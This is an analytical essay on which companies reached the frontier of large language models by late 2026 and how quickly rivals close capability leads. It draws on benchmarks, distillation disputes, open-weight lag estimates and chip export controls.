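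Small gaps on the index don't mean much, because a model can gain 3 points by improving 20 points on a single science test that counts for 15% of the total. Large gaps are more informative. Mistral Large 4, from the best-known European startup, scored 26. Scores from the current version of the index, 5.0, can't be compared with last summer's because the firm has changed the tests.

### Microsoft

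Microsoft had revenue of $110 billion in its 2018 financial year, a large cloud business, and click data from Bing. In 2015, its Beijing research lab had published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train networks with more than 100 layers. But Microsoft lacked the engineering to train large language models quickly, as its technology chief, Kevin Scott, learned from BERT.

In 2021 Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia announced a language model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. They had trained it on only 270 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about half a token per parameter, which was a poor use of compute. Microsoft had the chips, but nobody yet knew how best to divide compute between model size and training data. The next year DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than the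 Microsoft and Nvidia model on most tests and used about a third less compute, by a standard estimate (six times parameters times tokens).

By then Microsoft was relying on OpenAI for its main products. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the companies' contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the compute it could use to train a model. According to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*, Microsoft used 15,000 Nvidia chips to train MAI-1-preview, an in-house model introduced in August 2025. That October, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence alone.

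Mustafa Suleyman, who had come from the startup Inflection to run Microsoft's AI division, presented the division's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters to process each token. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) relayed Microsoft's claim that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. Microsoft said it had trained the model from scratch without imitating the output of any other lab's system. That would make the result better evidence of Microsoft's own ability, since imitating a stronger model is an easier way to approach its performance.

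Microsoft's later claims are harder to judge. In October, *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the company's AI chief had told staff about a model that beat OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. A month later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) made more modest public claims, including that its coding model, MAI Code 2, reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. That could be a very good bargain, but the missing 4% may be the hardest tasks, which distinguish a frontier model. According to Inc. Russia, Suleyman himself called these "very early days" and expects Microsoft to build all its own frontier models only by 2030.

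### Baidu

Of the companies on Lehman's list, Baidu had the best claim to have recognized early that deep learning would be important. It set up a deep learning institute in 2013, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked on speech recognition in Baidu's California lab in 2014 and 2015. Baidu also dominated search in China and had revenue of about $15 billion in 2018.

In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech on growing amounts of data, and found that the error followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data multiplied the error by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, an error of 10% falls to 8% with ten times the data and to 6.4% with a hundred times. A company that trusted this curve could estimate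 how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. OpenAI published a fuller study of scaling in language models in January 2020 and trained GPT-3 soon afterwards, while Baidu did much less with the result.

Baidu released its first Ernie language model in 2019. It was a variation on BERT that hid whole names and phrases during training instead of single word fragments. By the end of 2021, Baidu had a version with 260 billion parameters. But it did not present its chatbot, Ernie Bot, until March 2023, and the recorded demonstrations disappointed investors. It opened the bot to the general public that August.

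Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, argued for keeping the company's best models closed, then reversed course in 2025 after DeepSeek's open-weight models had won over many Chinese developers. In November 2026 Baidu released another lower-cost model and published its weights, PYMNTS reported. Baidu may have fallen behind because it had a search business to protect. Google did too, but it had far more money to recover with. American limits on chip exports have also held Baidu back since 2022, but they probably explain less, because they applied equally to DeepSeek and Moonshot, two much younger Chinese companies that overtook it.

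### Yandex

Yandex was by far the smallest company on the list, with revenue of less than $2 billion in 2018. It led the Russian search market and had used machine learning to rank pages since 2009. It ran a school of data analysis that trained many of its engineers. In 2017 it had launched a voice assistant, Alice.

Yandex did well at first for a company of its size. In June 2022 it released YaLM 100B, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine. Sanctions cut Yandex off from new American chips, many of its engineers emigrated, and its co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned as chief executive after the European Union sanctioned him.

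In 2024 the Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for a little over $5 billion. The Russian company kept developing models for Alice, but it built its 2025 flagship, YandexGPT 5 Pro, starting from the weights of an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. This was sensible because it saved most of the cost of pretraining, but it suggests that Yandex was no longer trying to reach the frontier alone.

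Yandex's parent company kept a data center in Finland and some of the engineers who had left Russia, and renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17 billion to supply Microsoft with computing power. So part of the old Yandex contributes to frontier AI as a supplier to another company on Lehman's list.

### Amazon

Amazon had plenty of compute in 2018 because it ran the world's largest cloud business. It had also begun designing its own AI chips, and it employed about 10,000 people on its Alexa voice assistant and the devices that use it. These employees had built Alexa mainly to recognize a fixed range of requests, and that experience did not transfer easily to models that write free text.

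Amazon's early language models attracted little attention, and from 2023 it bet mainly on Anthropic. It put $8 billion into the startup by the end of 2024, and Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main supplier of computing for training. Amazon then built a group of data centers for Anthropic with about half a million of its own Trainium chips. The partnership let Amazon sell Claude to its cloud customers and prove its chips on a demanding job without training a leading model itself.

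Amazon's own models have improved in the meantime. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported Amazon's tests of its previous flagship, Nova 2 Pro. The model equaled or beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Amazon chose those tests, so the results probably make Nova 2 Pro look stronger against its rivals than it was.

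On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Amazon built it in about six months, after merging its AI, chip and quantum computing teams, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's internal software engineering test, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Kimi beat Ergo on DeepSWE, another coding test, by 77.9% to 74.2%, but Ergo was faster and slightly cheaper, averaging 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task against Kimi's 21.7 minutes and $1.58. These results suggest that Amazon is competitive with the best open-weight developers but not yet with Anthropic, which it funded.

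### Apple

Apple had more money than any other company on the list, with revenue of $266 billion in its 2018 financial year. In April 2018 it hired John Giannandrea, who until then had run both search and AI at Google. He had headed Lehman's own organization, so it was reasonable of Lehman to include Apple.

Apple preferred small models that run on the phone, partly to protect privacy. When it launched Apple Intelligence in 2024, its on-device model had about 3 billion parameters, and the software could pass harder requests to ChatGPT. In March 2025 Apple postponed a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, and that summer the head of its models team left for Meta. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini.

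Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year to rent an AI model. That is about a twentieth of the $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Safari. Apple's capital spending in 2025 was about $13 billion, less than a sixth of Microsoft's. Apple did not reach the frontier, and its spending suggests that it never meant to. Its control of the iPhone has so far protected it from the consequences.

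### Where capability seemed likely to come from in 2020

Lehman named search engines and large technology companies because he was thinking about search. People who studied general AI had a different list. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to identify every active project to build AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. They worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization.

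The survey found 72 projects in 37 countries. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, that aimed to simulate brains. About half the projects belonged to private companies. Almost half were based in the United States, and only five were based in China. Of the companies on Lehman's list, the survey's overview of the field included research groups at Microsoft and Baidu, but nothing from Amazon, Apple or Yandex. The survey largely left out companies that worked on narrower AI, so a company's absence did not mean that it lacked good engineers.

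Fitzgerald and colleagues counted staff and did not forecast who would succeed. Among the companies, staff size was a fairly good guide to success, since DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the frontier, but it was a poor guide to which methods would work. The two brain projects have since ended without producing anything like a chatbot, and many of the smaller projects used hand-designed models of reasoning that contributed little to today's systems.

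The survey also described the field as largely unchanged since 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues gathered their data between June and September 2020, just as GPT-3 was becoming known. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all founded within the next three years, so no list of existing projects could have included them.

### The builders that Lehman did not name

Anthropic began in early 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction. Dario had led research at OpenAI, and others who left had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling curves behind it, so they took the tacit knowledge that Microsoft had struggled to acquire two years earlier. Anthropic's first $124 million came from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2022 it raised another $580 million, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed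 that November.

Anthropic's early funding was enough to build a model resembling GPT-3 but not to keep up with OpenAI. Google invested about $300 million around the end of 2022 and had committed more than $3 billion by early 2025, in addition to Amazon's $8 billion. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers, a market that Google's managers apparently neglected. It released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, IBTimes UK, 2026) and Fable 5.2 in November.

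Lehman's email oddly omits Meta, then called Facebook. The company already had Yann LeCun's research center and maintained PyTorch, the software that most researchers now use to build neural networks. In July 2019 its researchers showed with RoBERTa that Google had not trained BERT for long enough, and they beat Google's results using ten times as much text. Lehman may have left Facebook out because it had no search engine, but he included Apple, which didn't have one either.

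By autumn 2026 Meta had recovered from the failure of Llama 4. Its Muse Wonder model scored 1857 on Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA test, which compares models' finished work on professional tasks, against 1866 for Opus 5.5. The 9-point gap means Muse Wonder would win about 49% of direct comparisons with Opus 5.5. Each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two models are effectively tied on this test.

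Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after telling OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year. He raised money on that scale, hired researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and in 2024 built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 briefly led the Intelligence Index. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

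Grok then fell well behind and recovered quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6 had scored 61 on the index as it then stood, up from 38 for Grok 4.3. That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model of the time and 2 points behind Anthropic's. But in November Musk said the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted Grok 5 would overtake it in two or three months, but IBTimes UK noted that he offered no independent results to support this.

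DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American export controls. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023. It trained its V3 model on only 2,048 chips in about 57 days and put the cost at $5.6 million. That figure covers the rental value of the chips for the final run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and the chips themselves, so the true cost was much higher. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 from the previous year, with open weights and an unusually full description of its methods.

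Moonshot is another Chinese startup founded in 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked with Google researchers on XLNet, which beat BERT on 20 tests in 2019. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, later paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. The firm named SpaceX, Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese startup Z.ai, none of which was on Lehman's list, as the developers that had come within ten points of first place since early June.

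The last column of the table below shows the distance from the frontier on the Intelligence Index in the month shown. The July and August figures come from an older version of the index. Where these comparisons don't include a distance, the column shows the company's own test result or a dash.

| Company | Position in 2018 | Route taken | Best model in late 2026 | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
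| Microsoft | Large cloud business, Bing, small deep learning teams | Funded OpenAI, then built its own models | MAI-Thinking-1; MAI Code 2 for coding | Own tests: 96% of Opus 5.5 in coding |
| Baidu | Leading Chinese search engine, early deep learning lab | Built Ernie | Ernie models | – |
| Yandex | Leading Russian search engine | Built its own, then adapted Alibaba's | Alice AI models | – |
| Amazon | Largest cloud business, Alexa | Funded Anthropic and built its own models | Ergo | Own tests: behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
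| Apple | Richest on the list, Siri | Built small models and licensed large ones | Models based on Gemini | – |
| Anthropic | Did not exist | Left OpenAI, took money and chips from cloud companies | Claude Fable 5.2 | First (November) |
| Meta | Strong research center | Built its own models, then rebuilt its team | Muse Wonder | Under 10 points with an earlier model (July) |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Did not exist | Raised private money and built its own data centers | Grok 4.6 | 2 points (August) |
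| DeepSeek | Did not exist | Used a hedge fund's money and chips | DeepSeek v4 Pro | – |
| Moonshot | Did not exist | Took money from Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Within 3 points with Kimi K3 (July) |

### Did cloud money make the difference?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot reached or approached the frontier with money from large cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic did better than their backers' in-house labs. A startup can concentrate on one model, as OpenAI did, and can offer researchers shares whose value depends on that model.

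But the comparison is partly circular. Microsoft lagged behind OpenAI in part because it had signed away the right to compete, and Amazon had less reason to build a leading model once it could sell Anthropic's. Both companies made fast progress when they tried harder. Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1 about seven months after the new agreement with OpenAI, and Amazon needed about six months for Ergo. They were helped by the published methods and open-weight models available by 2026, but their weakness in 2023 still probably reflected their strategy more than any limit on what a large company can build.

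Cloud companies have also funded startups that failed to keep up. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and Adept also took money from Microsoft, but both lost their leading staff in license-and-hire deals the next year. Microsoft also made a small investment in Mistral, whose latest large model is 39 points behind Fable 5.2. Looking only at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore makes cloud funding seem more reliably successful than it has been, although the startups were certainly not all equally promising.

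Other cases show that cloud backing is unnecessary. SpaceX built its own data centers, DeepSeek relied on a hedge fund, and Google and Meta have stayed at or near the front with their own labs. Alibaba owned a large part of Moonshot while also developing its own models. Artificial Analysis reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3% on a test of banking tasks, just ahead of Grok 4.6.

The companies that succeeded seem to have had both control of a large computing cluster and senior people who had already trained large models and could decide how to use it. A startup can get access to a cluster through investment from a cloud provider. Apple and Amazon could easily have afforded such a cluster in 2018, but their leaders did not yet want to devote so much of it to a single language model.

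### Is Anthropic outside Google and Amazon?

Lehman's "even a startup" implied a company independent of Google, and Anthropic is only partly independent. According to court filings that The New York Times reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%, but had no voting rights and no board seat. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

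Google can therefore earn something when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, but probably not enough to make up for the lost sale, so Anthropic is still mostly a competitor for Google's managers. In an invented example, Google would have kept $40 of every $100 the customer spent. Anthropic receives the $100 instead and spends $50 of it on computing. Half of that goes to Google, which makes $10 at a 40% margin. If Anthropic keeps $20 as profit, Google's 14% share of that is worth $2.80. Google recovers $12.80 of the $40 it lost.

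The cloud companies have more influence over Anthropic as chip suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic could replace their money by selling shares to other investors, but it can't quickly replace hundreds of thousands of chips or the data centers that hold them. In a shortage, Google has to decide whether a chip should train Gemini or serve Anthropic. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as Google's, so no single supplier could easily stop it. But this requires extra engineering to make the same model run well on three kinds of hardware.

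OpenAI was less independent of Microsoft when it released ChatGPT than Anthropic is of any one backer today. It had agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in products that competed with OpenAI's. Their 2025 agreement let OpenAI look for computing elsewhere, and within days OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. But The News International reported that the agreement also gave Microsoft 27% of OpenAI and extended its access to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032. If OpenAI builds a far better model before then, Microsoft will have a claim to use it.

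Regulators have so far accepted that Anthropic is a separate company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the US government first proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would harm its ability to compete. The government dropped the demand in March 2025.

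## How long does a lead last before rivals catch up?

A lead among the top companies can now last only a few weeks. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the two models tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were three points ahead of both.

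Most published estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. They indicate how long it takes for almost any company to be able to do what only the leaders could do before, so they are a fair test of Lehman's assumption that rivals could obtain the technology.

### Lead time and capability gap

Lead time is how many months a follower takes to match the leader's current system. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's on the same date. In the invented example below, the follower always reaches the leader's score six months later.

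| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lead time | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 104 | 100 | 6 months | 4 |
| July, year 1 | 112 | 104 | 6 months | 8 |
| January, year 2 | 128 | 112 | 6 months | 16 |

The follower stays the same amount of time behind, but the gap in capability doubles every half-year because the leader is improving faster and faster. A company wondering how long it can charge more than its competitors should look at the lead in time, while the capability gap matters more to anyone worried about what the leader could do to its competitors today.

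The pace has also changed on real measures. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. At a steady pace, a six-month lead would equal 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one.

Real progress comes in jumps, which makes the gap in scores and the lead time differ further. A new release widens the gap on the day it comes out but doesn't change the lead time that day. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. About a month later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown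 by half, while the lead time could have grown by a month at most.

### How capability spreads

Published research is the most straightforward way for rivals to catch up, because it lets them skip many of the experiments that failed. Researchers who change employers bring the know-how that papers leave out. Moonshot's founder, for instance, had worked at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

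Open weights help rivals even more, because they provide the trained model itself. A company can start from someone else's model and skip most of the cost of pretraining, as Yandex did with Alibaba's. But a large model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup for running it that uses 64 or more AI chips. Mozilla's report describes the model as open but impossible for most people who have it to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

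A follower can use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, even when the leader keeps its weights secret. The follower needs only the stronger model's answers to a great many questions. These answers serve as worked examples that the follower would otherwise have to get from paid experts or expensive trial and error. Distillation works best when the answers include the model's reasoning, so leading developers now hide much of that reasoning.

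Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The White House had already accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3 (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*). Moonshot credited Kimi K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts.

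The dates suggest that both are partly right. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to learn from Fable's answers. Those answers could have improved the last stages of training, but they can't account for the long pretraining that a 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Distillation alone also can't put a follower ahead, because somebody has to build the stronger model first.

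Rivals can sometimes catch up quickly just because they know an approach works. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came four months after OpenAI announced o1, the first such model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. OpenAI had published no recipe and hid o1's full reasoning, but it had shown that training a model to reason at length before answering works. A developer that knows this can put its whole budget into that approach, while the pioneer had to try several. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, in which case the announcement mattered less.

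### Reproducing GPT-3

The best historical evidence on what slows followers down comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research organization Rethink Priorities, examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, according to Rethink Priorities' summary of the study. Nobody could download a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B, which was also the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3.

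OpenAI was seven months ahead of DeepMind, a rich rival with its own chips and researchers, and nearly two years ahead of everyone who depended on public models. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders could easily have thought OpenAI's lead over it had lasted more than 18 months.

Compute was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022). Only well-funded companies, and collaborations between companies, universities and governments, managed to build them. But *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022) found that the cost of copying GPT-3 fell considerably within two years, because computing became cheaper and others published information and free software. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do also sped followers up.

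Engineering experience was scarce as well. Meta had plenty of chips and a published design to follow, but hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months. Microsoft had lost six months in a similar way with BERT. Secrecy added to the delay. OpenAI described GPT-3's design but kept the weights, and in 2023 it did not disclose even the size of GPT-4. Rivals can't learn such details from papers if they aren't published, but secrecy doesn't stop employees from leaving or customers from recording the model's answers.

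### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, thought in 2023 that such leads were ending. He posted a document called *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI* on Google's internal servers in early April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a company from its competitors. An anonymous person shared the document on a public chat server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said they disagreed with it, as did other researchers they had asked.

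Sernau claimed that Google was losing its edge to open-source developers, not to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). These developers had been building on LLaMA, a Meta language model that had leaked a few weeks earlier. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Google's Internal Memo* lists some of the evidence. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, supposedly reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and a technique called LoRA let people adapt a model cheaply on ordinary hardware by training a small set of added parameters.

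The Vicuna figure was much weaker than it looked. Its makers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade the answers. Copying the style of a good answer is easier than copying the ability to produce one. When SemiAnalysis later compared models on four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period counted as 100, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2, which Meta released three months after Sernau's memo, averaged 39.9. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. They then improved faster, and in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

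Sernau was right that neither company had a secret that could keep others out for long, but he underestimated how often the leaders would renew their advantage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and valuable tasks possible. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware cited. Even a lead of a few months can evidently support a business if the company keeps renewing it.

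In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert also suggested that closed developers might pull further ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A developer that only gives away its weights sees little of that feedback. This would bring back an advantage much like the one Google got from its users' clicks, which Lehman had expected deep learning to make less important.

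### Three months or six?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models at the start of December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models from different dates. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 led with 368.

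Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days passed after the release, so any such figure depends on when it is measured. Raschka's method also tends to understate how far behind followers are. If one closed model scores 330 in June and the next scores 345 in September, an open model that scores 337 counts as matching the September model, although its score is about halfway between the two.

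The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That was between the scores of two OpenAI models from six to seven months earlier, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

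These estimates differ partly because of timing. Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 by mid-August, when the model was roughly four to five months behind on the same scale. The two studies also compared different sets of open and closed models. Raschka included only models available to the public, while Epoch AI's security comparison included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected companies.

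How long a lead lasts probably also depends on the kind of task, and followers may catch up sooner on short tasks than on long ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test on an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. When attacking simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. It kept pace with a newer model up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute used few networks and considered these results weaker evidence.

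The lag in cybersecurity has nevertheless been shrinking. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In general ability, by contrast, the average lag measured by Epoch AI rose slightly, from three months and 7 points in an October 2025 analysis to four months and 8 points in one covering January to May 2026.

Trends like these are a poor basis for forecasts. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on one index and found that open models would draw level on 3 December. In *Prediction*, Dborin also looked at 18 benchmarks together and found a steady lag of just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days. Mozilla estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could handle, but that this length was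 doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the outcome of Dborin's forecast suggests treating this one with caution.

### Do benchmarks flatter followers?

Public benchmarks probably understate how far rivals trail the leader. Developers can see the questions and may train on similar ones, even without meaning to cheat. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it based 60% of the score on tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may come from the subjects of the new tests, which the firm also changed.

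Estimates of how far a model trails the leaders can depend heavily on the evidence used, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and most likely six, because it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. It also got its scores at maximum effort, typically using far more text per task than the leading closed models. His estimate is a personal judgment, made before many people had tried the model, but Epoch AI also found open-weight models weaker in practical work. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The leading closed models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those.

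The leaders don't win every test. GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, with a score of 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's completed 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Someone on a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the weaker model, which may make up for some of the difference on easier targets.

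### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use release dates, but companies often finish models long before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 seven months before the public did. The lead in development is the measured lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's delay. If a follower releases a comparable model three months after the leader, but the leader held its model back for five months and the follower for one, the real lead is seven months.

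Outsiders rarely know how long these delays are. OpenAI gave a glimpse in November 2026, when it published figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* pointed out that they showed a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the company's next internal model. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. But its main competitors have unreleased models too, so the figures are better evidence of its lead over the public than of its lead over Anthropic or Google. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own work, including AI research.

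### Chips and export controls

American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022, but they were slow to work at first. Nvidia designed a chip, the H800, that fell just below the limit. The US government took about a year to ban it, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime, according to Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on H800s.

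The shortage first hurt Chinese companies' ability to run their models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was so slow after its July 2025 launch that the company publicly acknowledged the complaints. Mint suggested that this helps explain why Chinese developers give away their weights, since foreign companies with better chips can then run the models for customers. If so, the controls have slowed Chinese developers but also encouraged them to share their models.

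Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licenses for certain overseas data centers that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators already supplying it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

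Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. The source is anonymous and describes the worst case, and Moonshot is already looking for more computing power in Europe.

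Longer intervals between releases could increase the average lag. If each major model is three months behind when it comes out and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. With yearly releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce these figures, and another developer might release a better open model in the meantime. Tom's Hardware also gave nine months as a possible future lag for Chinese models, mainly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

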